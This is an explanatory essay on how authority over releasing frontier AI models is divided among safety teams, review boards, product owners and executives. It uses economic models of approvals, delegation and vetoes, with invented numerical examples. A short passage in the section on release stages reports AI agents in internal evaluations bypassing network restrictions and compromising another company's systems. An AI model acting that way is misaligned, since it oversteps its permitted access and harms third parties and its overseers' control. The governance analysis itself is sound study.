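# Who decides whether an AI model is released: the division of authority among safety teams, review boards and product owners

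## What a release decision consists of and how authority over it can be divided

A release decision is a developer's choice about whether, when and to whom to make an AI model available outside the team that built it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft make this choice for the large general-purpose models they train. A developer can put a model in a consumer app, sell access to it through an interface that other companies' software calls (an API), or publish its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, because they might help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, or might act against their operators' instructions. Several developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which are rules for testing such models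 and deciding whether to release them.

The people who best understand a model's dangers often don't have the final say on releasing it. Safety staff test the model, product managers plan its launch, executives approve or refuse the release, and a board of directors supervises the executives. How a company divides authority among them affects what happens when one objects.

### The stages of a release

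A developer makes decisions about a model's release for months before launch day. It decides whether to train the model further and whether to let its own staff use it, and it may offer the model to selected customers before offering it to everyone. After launch it must decide whether to change the model and, at some point, whether to withdraw it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a preprint with proposals for making developers answerable, calls a release "the last of potentially hundreds of decisions". It includes small early choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, because these can determine whether a model launches before anyone formally considers the question.

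OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), has a similar scope. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to offer to outsiders, some AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that only employees use, and updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. For models at Critical, the higher of its two danger levels, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the models.

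Developers often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that far less is known about how they decide on internal use than about public launches. Internal use can affect people outside the company without any launch decision. Between May and July 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, agents that OpenAI was running in its own training and cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

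After launch, a developer can block particular users, cap how often people call the model, filter or remove capabilities, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023, *Deployment corrections*). Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many customers to depend on it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams worry that companies will be more hesitant to shut down models that many customers depend on.

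The decision to release a model is separate from the choice of release settings, but depends on it. These settings, or release properties, include who gets access, what the model refuses to do, how it behaves by default and how the developer monitors its use. A developer might reasonably give forty vetted security firms a model that it would keep from the public. Often an executive approves the launch, while product staff set many of the defaults and have most of the debates about them. The approval is therefore reliable only for the settings the executive considered. OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment if earlier reports no longer apply after the company starts letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or publishes its weights.

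### The parties and what they know

A safety team tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour and assesses its safeguards. Its members know first-hand what the tests found, how hard the testers tried and what they didn't have time to try. They typically get little credit for a launch that goes well and share the blame for a danger they missed, which pushes them towards caution. However, those who hold shares in the company also gain when it grows.

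The product owner is the person or group accountable for a product's features, schedule and use. Product owners know what customers are asking for, what competitors seem about to ship and how ready the software is. Companies usually reward them for usage, revenue and meeting deadlines.

A review body is a standing group, inside or outside the company, that examines proposed releases and advises on them or approves them. It works mostly from other people's reports, but it can compare successive releases because it sees them all. Its members' freedom to speak depends a good deal on who appoints them and who can remove them.

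The chief executive hears from all sides, usually in summary, and is responsible for money, reputation and safety together. The chief executive reports to the board of directors. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983), a classic economics paper on organisations, says such boards always have the power to hire, fire and pay the top managers and to ratify and monitor important decisions. Most outside directors have their main job elsewhere, and they have the least direct contact with the test results. Fama and Jensen think concern for reputation, more than the fee, keeps these directors diligent.

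Because the people who know most are not the most senior, the person entitled to decide may not be the one who effectively decides. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior can always overrule her subordinate, but she holds back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, because intervening uninformed could lead to a worse choice. She is more likely to approve his proposal without examining it when she is overloaded or the decision is urgent.

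The theory of formal and real authority is general and was not developed by studying AI companies, but it is easy to see how it could apply to one. If a chief executive receives a long test report the evening before a launch, the chief executive has the formal authority, but whoever wrote the one-page summary has much of the real authority. That person could be the head of safety or the product owner.

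### Six decision rights

A decision right is a recognised power over a decision. Six of them matter for releases:

- To propose is to put a release up for decision, with its terms and its date.
- To advise is to give a recommendation that the decider may reject.
- To approve is to give a consent without which the release cannot go ahead.
- To veto is to stop a release in a way that other parties at the same level cannot set aside.
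- To override is to decide, from a higher level, against a recommendation or a refusal.
- To halt is to interrupt something already under way, such as a training run or a live service.

Approval and veto differ in what happens when the person holding the power does not respond. A release that needs approval waits, while one subject only to a veto proceeds.

Suppose a safety team objects on Friday to a launch that the chief executive has approved for Monday. If the team can only advise, the launch goes ahead unless the team changes the chief executive's mind. If the team has a veto, the launch is off unless the product owner persuades the team or someone with the power to override it. If the approval is reversible, the model launches on Monday, but a higher body such as the board may undo the decision later. Reversal prevents only harm that has not happened by then, and only if the developer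 can still withdraw the model. A developer can switch off an API but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues leave openly published models out of their scheme because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that meaningful control over irreversible decisions has to come beforehand.

The difference between advice and a veto can be smaller in practice. A recommendation has more influence if an executive who rejects it must do so on the record and under her own name, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. If the product owner can have the holder of a veto moved to another job, the veto is weaker. The same preprint treats a power to stop as only a claim if nobody has ever used or tested it.

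A company can also give more people the right to halt than the right to approve. On Toyota's production line, any worker can stop work by pulling the "andon cord". In the COVID-19 vaccine trials that O'Brien and colleagues describe, either the manufacturer or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill, but regulators reviewed the recommendation to restart. Some stoppages may turn out to have been unnecessary, and shutting down a widely used model can break customers' applications and, in some industries, endanger lives. O'Brien and colleagues want a design under which corrections happen when, and only when, they are needed, but they do not recommend how to divide the power.

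### Keeping the proposer apart from the approver

Fama and Jensen split a decision into four steps: initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to carry out), implementation (carrying out the chosen proposals) and monitoring (measuring how the people involved performed and rewarding them accordingly). The same people usually handle initiation and implementation, so Fama and Jensen group these steps as "decision management". They group ratification and monitoring as "decision control".

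Fama and Jensen argue for separating management from control because the managers who launch and run a large corporation's projects own little of it, so most of the gain or loss falls on shareholders. Without oversight, these managers are more likely to act in their own interest. The shareholders can't take over, because there are too many of them and the detailed knowledge is spread among employees at every level, who can't pass it on without some expense. Fama and Jensen find that corporations, large professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits handle this by having people with the knowledge propose and execute decisions while others ratify and monitor them. One person may manage some decisions and control others, but nobody has exclusive rights to do both for the same decision. In a small firm whose owners know everything relevant and bear the losses themselves, the separation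 would cost more than it saved, so the owners both manage and control decisions.

The product owner typically initiates a release, an executive ratifies it and engineers implement it. Monitoring includes both watching the live model and checking whether the people who pushed for the launch judged it well. On this view, a company should worry if its product owner both proposes an update and approves it, or decides which test results the approver sees.

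The argument applies only partly to AI safety. For Fama and Jensen, residual risk is the uncertainty in what is left for a company's owners after it has paid everyone else. In AI safety, it is the risk of harm that remains once safeguards are in place, and much of it falls on people who own no shares and have no vote. Separating the steps protects the people the ratifiers answer to, so a board could protect its shareholders' money well and still accept too much risk on the public's behalf.

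### An invented release

Take an invented developer that has just finished training a model with a talent for writing software. Its written rules divide the remaining steps like this:

| Step | Proposes | Advises | Approves | May delay or halt | Accepts the residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company | Research lead | Safety team | Research lead | (blank) | (blank) |
| Offer to 40 selected customers | Product owner | Safety team, review body | Chief executive | Review body, for ten working days | Chief executive |
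| Offer to everyone | Product owner | Safety team, review body | Chief executive | (blank) | (blank) |
| Change the model | Product owner | Safety team | Product owner | (blank) | (blank) |
| Withdraw the model | Safety team | Product owner | Chief executive | On-call engineer, for 24 hours | (blank) |

The trial with forty customers goes well, and the chief executive sets a date for the general launch. Two days before it, a tester finds a prompt that makes the model produce working attack code in three of twenty attempts. The safety team tells the product owner and writes to the chief executive, who is travelling. The review body next meets in eight days, and it had the power to delay only the trial. Nobody has broken a rule, and the model is released on schedule. The on-call engineer may then take it offline for a day, and is the first person with the power to stop the public release, but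 has that power only once the model is public.

Developers' rules seem to be vaguest in the last two columns, though this is based on a handful of documents and not a survey. A right to delay is easy to overlook because it falls between advice and a veto. Its holder cannot block a release but can postpone it for, say, five working days to repeat a test. When Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who can stop a deployment, they exclude anyone who can only request a delay. Someone who can impose a delay has more power because nobody has to approve it. Product owners can fairly complain that repeated short delays are harder to plan around than a single refusal, which is a reason to limit their number and length. OpenAI's framework does address delay. Under it, the company's internal review body cannot hold up a decision, and leadership may decide without that body.

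The same document makes the chief executive, or someone they designate, responsible for accepting residual risk. Microsoft's framework is looser. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it requires a recommendation that includes, among other things, reasons why a model's marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk, and it leaves the final decision to certain executive officers "or their delegates". The assessment gave Microsoft 75% for having clearly defined risk owners and noted that the framework does not specify those owners any further.

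Rosenbacke and colleagues want a company to record, before it acts, which named person owns each consequential decision; a title alone is not enough. They acknowledge that this could make people timid, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. To counter this, they would judge the decision by what its owner knew at the time and whether the owner disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. In the invented case, the chief executive had accepted the risk of a trial with forty customers and a model whose refusals held, but nobody had accepted the risk of a public launch with refusals that failed three times in twenty.

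## How the number of required approvals changes the errors made

The invented developer could have required a second approval for its public launch, say from the head of its safety team. A second approver would stop some unsafe models that the chief executive lets through, but would also hold back some safe ones. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) modelled this kind of trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, mainly with whole economies in mind. In a market, one firm can take up an idea that another has turned down, whereas a bureaucracy drops an idea if any level rejects it. Sah and Stiglitz add that the analysis has implications for the internal structure of large businesses.

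### Approvals in series and in parallel

In the model, each reviewer either accepts or rejects a project. Reviewers lack full information, so they sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones, though they are more likely to accept a good project than a bad one. Each reviewer accepts a given project with probability p.

Sah and Stiglitz call two reviewers in series a hierarchy. The project goes ahead only if both accept it, so if each accepts independently with probability p, the chance is p². They call two reviewers in parallel a polyarchy. One acceptance is then enough, so the project goes ahead if the first reviewer accepts it, or if the first rejects it and the second accepts it. The chance of that is p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p).

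For AI releases, the two possible errors are releasing an unsafe model and withholding a safe one. Requiring every reviewer to approve (series approval) lets through fewer models, both safe and unsafe, than requiring only one to approve (parallel approval). Series approval therefore leads to fewer unsafe releases but withholds more safe models.

Vetoes give the same results as required approvals. A release that either of two reviewers can veto needs the consent of both, while one that is blocked only if both veto it needs the consent of just one. Sah and Stiglitz point out that the practical difference is that reviewers with a veto have to tell the others what they have rejected.

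### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 80% of a company's proposed releases are safe, and a reviewer approves 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. Releasing a safe model gains 1 unit, releasing an unsafe one loses L units, and withholding a model gains and loses nothing. The last three columns of the table give the net gain per 100 proposals.

| Rule | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | L = 1 | L = 5 | L = 20 |
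|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 68.0 | 52.0 | −8.0 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 81% | 4% | 64.0 | 60.8 | 48.8 |
| Two reviewers, one is enough | 99% | 36% | 72.0 | 43.2 | −64.8 |
| Three reviewers, two must approve | 97.2% | 10.4% | 75.7 | 67.4 | 36.2 |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 72.9% | 0.8% | 58.2 | 57.5 | 55.1 |

Requiring a second approval changes the outcome only when the second reviewer rejects a model that the first approved. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 proposed models are safe and 200 are unsafe, and that the first reviewer approves 720 of the safe models and 40 of the unsafe ones. If the second reviewer would reject 72 of those safe models and 32 of those unsafe ones, requiring both approvals blocks 72 more safe models and prevents 32 unsafe releases. The requirement is therefore worthwhile if releasing an unsafe model is more than 72/32,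 or 2.25, times as harmful as blocking a safe one.

Sah and Stiglitz explain the result in terms of mixed reviews. A project should go ahead if both reviewers like it and be rejected if both dislike it, so the choice of structure matters only when they disagree. Series approval rejects every project with mixed reviews, and parallel approval accepts every one. In the example, models with mixed reviews are worth releasing only if L is below 2.25, so parallel approval is better below that figure and series approval is better above it. A single reviewer's results are exactly halfway between the two, so one reviewer is never better than both arrangements.

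The threshold depends on the share of proposals that are safe. If only half were safe, requiring a second approval would be worthwhile once L exceeded about 0.56.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the model to committees, in which every member examines a project and it goes ahead if enough of them accept it. In the example, a majority of three releases more safe models and fewer unsafe ones than a single reviewer does, so if reviews cost nothing, it is better whatever L is. Per 1,000 proposals, two approvals in series prevent about 13 more unsafe releases than the majority of three does but hold back about 130 more safe models, so they are better only when L exceeds about 10.1. If L is that high, a company with three reviewers would do better still by requiring all three to agree.

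According to Sah and Stiglitz, a simple majority is the best rule if reviewers are as likely to accept a bad project as to reject a good one and a project picked at random would break even on average. The committee should require more approvals if bad projects are more common or more costly. A larger committee should also require more approvals, but the number should rise by less than one for each added member.

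L is hard to estimate for a frontier model, and it depends on whose losses it includes. A company that counted only its own losses might put L at 2 and prefer one approval to two. People who could be victims of a cyberattack might put it at 50 for the same model. If L were above 81, the harm from the few unsafe models that both reviewers approved would exceed the benefit from all the safe ones they approved. The company would then need better or more reviewers, or it should release nothing.

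### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

These figures assume that reviewers' judgments are independent, as Sah and Stiglitz say in a footnote. If they are, an unsafe model that the first reviewer approves is no more likely than other unsafe models to get the second reviewer's approval. Independence is unlikely when two reviewers read the same test report, trained in the same team, or both owe their jobs to the executive they advise.

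Suppose the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision half the time and judges independently the other half. The first reviewer approves 90% of safe models and the second approves 95% of those, so the pair approves 85.5% of safe models. The first reviewer approves 20% of unsafe models and the second approves 60% of those, so the pair approves 12% of unsafe models, three times as many as two independent reviewers would. Requiring the second approval is still worthwhile when L exceeds 2.25, but the benefit is half that of an independent second approval.

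Hospitals often require two nurses to check medicines for children, but the second check is rarely fully independent. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 young patients. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, reports that even where nurses carry out more than 90% of the double-checks, only about 1% of checks are fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's information or behaviour influences the second nurse, and such checks did not significantly reduce errors.

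It is less clear how much independent checks would help. Another review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking, but only three of its studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from other double checks. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and look at the first nurse's check only afterwards. A company could similarly give its second reviewer the test results without the first reviewer's summary.

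AI reviewers also share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. The ten judges therefore provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In the copying example, the correlation equals the share of the time the second reviewer copies the first. At 0.21, two required approvals would let through 7.4% of unsafe models instead of 4%.

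*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. This is a problem for a developer that wants its own best models to help review its next one. Using a different type of AI judge may not solve it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and another type, called decision models, tend to make the same errors. The paper covers only two decision models and does not establish whether the cause was shared training, unstated marking conventions or something else.

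Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. A company could test its human reviewers the same way, by giving them reports on models whose dangers it already knows.

### When an executive can override a "no"

A company might instead treat the second reviewer's objections as advice. Suppose a release needs the first reviewer's approval, and an executive overrides half of the second reviewer's objections at random. A safe model with the first approval has a 90% chance of getting the second and a 5% chance of being released over an objection. For an unsafe model, these chances are 20% and 40%. The company releases 85.5% of safe models and 12% of unsafe ones, the same as when the second reviewer copied the first reviewer's decision half the time. The figures are also the same if the second reviewer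 has a binding veto but misses half of the proposals, perhaps because the papers arrive too late.

However, the company's records would show how many objections an executive had overridden, whereas copying would look like agreement.

In practice, an executive would try to override only the mistaken objections. Suppose she overrides 80% of objections to safe models and 10% of objections to unsafe ones. The company then releases 88.2% of safe models and 5.6% of unsafe ones. If L is below 18, this is better than treating every objection as binding. Overrides help if the executive is more than L/2.25 times as likely to override an objection to a safe model as an objection to an unsafe one, which is about 4.4 times if L is 10. Overriding objections at random does harm whenever L is above 2.25.

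An executive could easily overestimate her own judgment here. Of every 104 objections in the example, 72 are to safe models, so she could truthfully say that most objections are false alarms. Overriding them all could still do more harm than good, because releasing each of the other 32 models would cause a loss of L. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer objects honestly, without exaggerating to get her attention.

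### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every company requires several approvals before it releases a model, across the industry a single company's decision to release is enough. If five developers have models with the same dangerous ability, any one of them can make that ability public.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a bias towards action that arises whenever several people can each act alone. In its model, each of N people makes an imperfect estimate of an action's value and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each person independently has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For five groups that each err 10% of the time, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. This can happen even if all five want what is best for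 everyone and have no bias in their estimates, because the most optimistic estimate determines whether the action is taken.

Internal review reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the five developers each have an unsafe model ready and a single reviewer like the one in the worked example. The chance that at least one releases its model is 67%. If every developer required two independent approvals, the chance would fall to 18%, still far above the 4% for one developer under the same rule.

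Shared mistakes do less harm when any one group can approve a release than when every group must. If the five groups in the 41% example always made the same mistakes, the chance of an unsafe release would fall to 10%.

Vetoes can cause the opposite problem. If any of five reviewers can block a release and each independently objects to 10% of safe models, together they will block 41% of safe models. Bostrom and colleagues call the two problems formally equivalent, with the sign reversed. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions.

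Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People in this position can share their data and reasoning, though this takes time, does not always produce agreement and may spread dangerous information. They can also set themselves a higher bar, by asking whether the action would still seem worthwhile if everyone else had judged it harmful. Or they can leave the decision to the group, for example by majority vote. If the five groups erred independently, a majority vote would approve an unsafe release less than 1% of the time. Competing developers would first have to agree to hold a vote and abide by it. It is also unclear who should vote. In one of the paper's examples, two of the three parties able to act are in favour, while nearly all of the millions of people affected are against.

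People who acted alone have sometimes been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to them presumably disagreed with leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues say that such successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They add that even if acting alone has done more good than harm, this could be because people were too deferential for other reasons.

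### Delay, cost and reviewers who relax

The figures so far don't include the time that reviews take. Sah and Stiglitz note in their 1988 paper that delay can make a project less valuable because its benefits come later and competitors may act first. Delays are longest when reviews happen in series and shortest when all members of a committee review at once. For AI models, delay can also help by giving testers more time to find problems.

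Reviews also cost money and take staff time. In the example, series approval takes an average of 1.76 reviews per proposal, because the second reviewer sees only what the first has approved. Parallel approval takes an average of 1.24. A committee of three takes three reviews, but a company could get the same decisions with an average of about 2.2 by calling in the third reviewer only when the first two disagree.

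The calculations also treat every refusal as final, since Sah and Stiglitz assume that no reviewer sees the same project twice. But a product owner may be able to propose the same model again a month later. If the owner keeps resubmitting an unsafe model unchanged, and two reviewers in series judge it afresh each time, its chance of approval rises from 4% on one attempt to 18% over five.

Finally, reviewers may change their standards if they know that someone else is checking. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers who can choose how strict to be are more lenient in series than in parallel. A reviewer in series knows that a colleague also examines everything that goes ahead. A reviewer in parallel has the final say on whatever she accepts, and another reviewer has already rejected some of the projects she sees. Leniency in series can be reasonable, because two checks can achieve the same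 result with a lower bar for each. But series approval may then no longer stop more bad projects than parallel approval. If each of the two reviewers in the example became lenient enough to pass 45% of unsafe models, together they would let through about 20%, as many as one reviewer with the original standards.

A reviewer may also stop checking altogether. In 1988 Sah and Stiglitz identified conditions under which each committee member does best to vote according to the evidence, but they compared this only with voting against the evidence, not with approving everything. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's hospital units, describes second checks that were "performative at best". Two nurses had to sign for each medicine, but they were short of time, and some thought the second check was unnecessary for familiar medicines.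 One asked why anyone should repeat the check when the dose had been right on Wednesday and hadn't changed since. Someone reviewing the sixth update to a model might feel the same way if the first five had caused no trouble.

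## Who should decide when the informed party is biased

The calculations in the previous section were mostly for honest reviewers with a fixed error rate. But a product owner who reports on an AI model usually wants to launch it, and a safety team may want more caution than the chief executive does. How much either of them finds out also depends on whether their findings will affect the decision. Economists have studied both problems since the 1970s, usually in the case of a boss and a subordinate choosing investments. They have worked out when a boss should ask the better-informed party for advice, when to let that party decide, and what limits to set.

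### Real authority when the executive is busy

Aghion and Tirole's model has a principal, here the chief executive, and an agent who researches projects for her. At first neither knows what the possible projects are worth. Capital letters stand for the principal's quantities and small letters for the agent's:

- B is her profit from the project she would like best, and b is his private benefit from the one he would like best. Private benefit includes things like new skills and career prospects.
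- α is the fraction of B that she can expect if his favourite goes ahead, and β is the fraction of b that he can expect if hers does. The closer these are to 1, the more the two agree.
- E is the probability that she learns what the projects are worth, and e is the probability that he does.
- C(E) and c(e) are the costs of the effort this takes.

Under central control, she picks her favourite if she knows the facts. If only he knows them, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it. If neither does, nothing goes ahead. Under delegation, he picks his favourite if he knows the facts and takes her suggestion if only she does. The expected payoffs are:

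| Arrangement | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Central control | EB + (1 − E)eαB − C(E) | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − c(e) |
| Delegation | eαB + (1 − e)EB − C(E) | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − c(e) |

Suppose the executive learns the facts with probability 0.3 and the subordinate with probability 0.6. Under central control, the executive decides from her own knowledge in 30% of cases. In another 42% (0.7 × 0.6), only the subordinate knows the facts, and his proposal determines the outcome. In the remaining 28%, neither knows and nothing happens. The subordinate therefore has more real authority than the executive, although she has all the formal authority.

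Overloading the boss widens the gap. She and her subordinate each work to learn the facts until the benefit of a slightly better chance no longer exceeds the extra effort. Learning the facts is worth (1 − αe)B to her, because she would receive αB anyway whenever he was informed. It is worth (1 − E)b to him, because his knowledge matters only when she has none. If more teams start reporting to her, she finds it harder to attend to any one of them, and E falls. If E falls to 0.1, his proposals settle 54% of cases even if he works no harder. He does work harder, because learning the facts is now worth 0.9b to him instead of 0.7b. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best with a somewhat overloaded boss, because subordinates can rely on her being too busy to overrule them.

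Delegation strengthens his incentive further, to (1 − βE)b, and weakens hers. Whether she gains depends on how closely their interests align. If α is 0.8, central control brings her 0.636B before effort costs. With E still at 0.3, delegation would bring her more if his chance of learning the facts rose above about 0.67. If α is 0.5, delegation would bring her less than central control even if he always learned the facts.

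When the informed party is a product owner, an executive with little time leaves most of the launch terms to him, so he has good reason to research what customers want. A safety team has less reason to work out which safeguards a model needs if the executive often overrules its proposals. Giving the team the final say on, for example, which tests a model must pass would encourage it to investigate more thoroughly, but the executive would have to accept some tests she thinks are excessive.

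Authority also affects what subordinates pass on. In the model, a subordinate under central control gains from helping his superior investigate only if β is greater than e, because a better-informed superior is more likely to impose her own choice. If e is 0.6, a product owner would share what he knows only if he expected his superior's preferred project to give him more than 60% of the benefit of his own. A safety team has the same reason to keep quiet if it expects to lose its safeguards once the executive understands how much they slow the product. In the basic model, an agent who has the final say never loses by sharing what he knows. Aghion and Tirole add that an agent whose project mainly benefits himself might submit it late to leave less time for checking, and that a sensible superior would examine a late proposal more closely.

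In Aghion and Tirole's model, the uninformed executive approves the agent's proposals because she expects even a project that suits him better to be no worse for her than doing nothing. That assumption fails for a dangerous AI model, whose release could leave her worse off. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a project that would lose her money. If the agent can prove what he knows, she can withhold approval until he shows that his proposal isn't that project. A safety case can serve this purpose. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The executive needs to refuse approval when the proof is missing, but she doesn't need to investigate everything herself.

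### Asking for advice or handing over the choice

Often the informed party can't prove anything and can only make a recommendation. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and that nobody can verify. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such messages in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

Some release decisions are matters of degree, such as how widely to offer a model. Suppose 0 is the narrowest access that could be best for the company, say a few vetted testers, and 1 is the widest, say every paying customer. Settings beyond both ends are possible, such as no outside access or published weights. The best setting is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The product owner knows where it is, but the executive doesn't. Her loss is the square of the distance between the chosen setting and the best one,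 so doubling the error quadruples her loss. The product owner has a bias of 0.1, meaning he always wants access 0.1 wider than the best setting.

If she acted on his exact figures, he would add 0.1 to each. Sobel and Crawford show that he can credibly reveal only which of several ranges the best setting lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.) In this example there are at most two ranges, below 0.3 and above it, and the executive picks the middle of whichever he reports, 0.15 or 0.65. When the best setting is exactly 0.3, he would like 0.4, which is equally far from both. He prefers 0.15 when the best setting is lower than 0.3 and 0.65 when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie about the range.

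Her average loss is 0.0308 if she asks him and 0.083 if she decides without any information. If she let him choose, every setting would be 0.1 too wide and her loss would be 0.1², or 0.01. She does better to let him choose and accept a small, constant bias than to keep control and receive vague advice.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a superior should delegate unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty. In the example, a product owner with a bias of 0.3 can't tell her anything useful, because he would claim that wide access was best almost regardless of what he knew. She loses 0.083 by deciding without his information and 0.09 by delegating. The two losses are equal at a bias of about 0.29.

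If the safety team wants access 0.1 narrower than the executive does, the losses are the same, but the ranges are reversed and divide at 0.7. When the team recommends wide access, the executive knows that the best setting is between 0.7 and 1. When it recommends restrictions, she knows only that the best setting is below 0.7. She therefore learns more when a safety team recommends wide access, or a product owner recommends holding back, than when either recommends what it is biased towards.

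Dessein also identifies cases in which the superior should give control to an intermediary. Suppose the product owner's bias is 0.3 and the executive lets a deputy with a bias of 0.1 decide. Their biases differ by only 0.2, which is small enough for the owner to share some information with the deputy, and the executive's loss falls to about 0.071. A slightly cautious deputy could also reduce the executive's loss when the informed party is a very cautious safety team.

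Dessein finds that a superior who delegates but keeps a veto is typically worse off than one who delegates without a veto, unless the conflict between superior and agent is extreme. This is probably because the agent tailors his proposals to get past the veto, which hides what he knows. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes this finding. In its model, a veto is better at any feasible level of conflict if it makes the agent drop poor projects he would otherwise carry out and such projects are likely enough. A veto over a product owner's launches is therefore most useful if he would often launch poor models without it. Likewise, a power to override a safety team's restrictions is most useful if the team would often impose restrictions that protect nobody.

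### Limits on what the informed party may choose

A superior can also delegate within limits. In work from 1977 and 1984, the economist Bengt Holmström studied a superior who commits to a set of permitted choices and lets the agent pick among them. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) finds that for small biases the best arrangement is almost always a cap. The agent chooses freely up to the cap, and the superior's own best guess applies above it. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which the best set of permitted choices is a single unbroken range, and shows that they hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

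If the product owner's bias is 0.1, the best cap is 0.9. He gets the setting he wants whenever the best setting is below 0.8. When it is higher, he picks 0.9, which is also the executive's best guess because it is the midpoint of the range from 0.8 to 1. Her loss falls to about 0.0087. If his bias is 0.3, the best cap is 0.7 and the improvement is much larger.

| Arrangement | Executive's average loss, bias 0.1 | Executive's average loss, bias 0.3 |
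|---|---|---|
| Decide uninformed | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Ask, then decide | 0.0308 | 0.083 |
| Delegate fully | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Delegate with the best cap | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

A safety team would face a minimum level of access instead of a cap. A team with a bias of 0.1 could choose any level from 0.1 up, and one with a bias of 0.3 could choose any level from 0.3 up. Either team could restrict who used the model but not withhold it entirely.

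These figures depend on all settings being equally likely to be best. Alonso and Matouschek show that if high values are rare enough relative to the bias, the superior should ignore the agent and impose her own best guess. An executive who knows that wide access is seldom right would then set a standard, narrow level of access without negotiating with the product owner. If narrow access is seldom right, she could treat a very cautious safety team the same way.

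Employees also need to believe that the superior will let choices within the limits stand. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) write that decision rights inside a firm are "loaned, not owned". Once the product owner has chosen 0.5, the executive can infer that 0.4 is best for her and reduce his choice to that. If she does, he will stop revealing what he knows. Alonso and Matouschek calculate when a superior who faces many such decisions will keep her word. At a bias of 0.1, she will respect the best cap only if she gives the next decision at least 31% as much weight as the current one, and this threshold rises to 75% at a bias of 0.3. A superior who cares less about future decisions does better to offer a short menu, such as vetted customers only or all customers. The calculation assumes that everyone learns the truth after each decision, but a company might never find out whether a model it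 held back was safe.

A cap resembles a capability threshold, the test result above which a developer requires extra safeguards or refuses to release a model. Both bind the executive before anyone has a stake in a particular launch. But a cap limits the product owner's choice regardless of what he reports, so he can't raise it by slanting his report. It also applies equally to harmless and dangerous models, whereas a threshold distinguishes between them if the measurement is sound. If somebody could measure the best setting and prove it, the executive could impose it and lose nothing.

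However, whoever designs or runs the tests can influence which side of a threshold a model falls on. A product owner might want short tests with unskilled attackers, while a cautious safety team might count an attacker's partial success as a full one. A company could use both devices by letting test results determine how widely the product owner may release the model, and having someone else run the tests.

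Authority can also change what an expert tries to learn. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert who can investigate what is best for himself, what is best for the decision-maker, or some of each. If he has the final say, he learns only what is best for himself. If he has to persuade the decision-maker, she discounts advice based on that information, which in some cases leads him to gather information equally useful to both. Asking for his advice then works better than delegating the decision to him. A product owner who must convince an executive might test for the dangers that worry the executive as well as the features customers like. A safety team that must convince the executive might study how much its safeguards inconvenience customers, which it could ignore if it had the final say.

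### Whether to release at all

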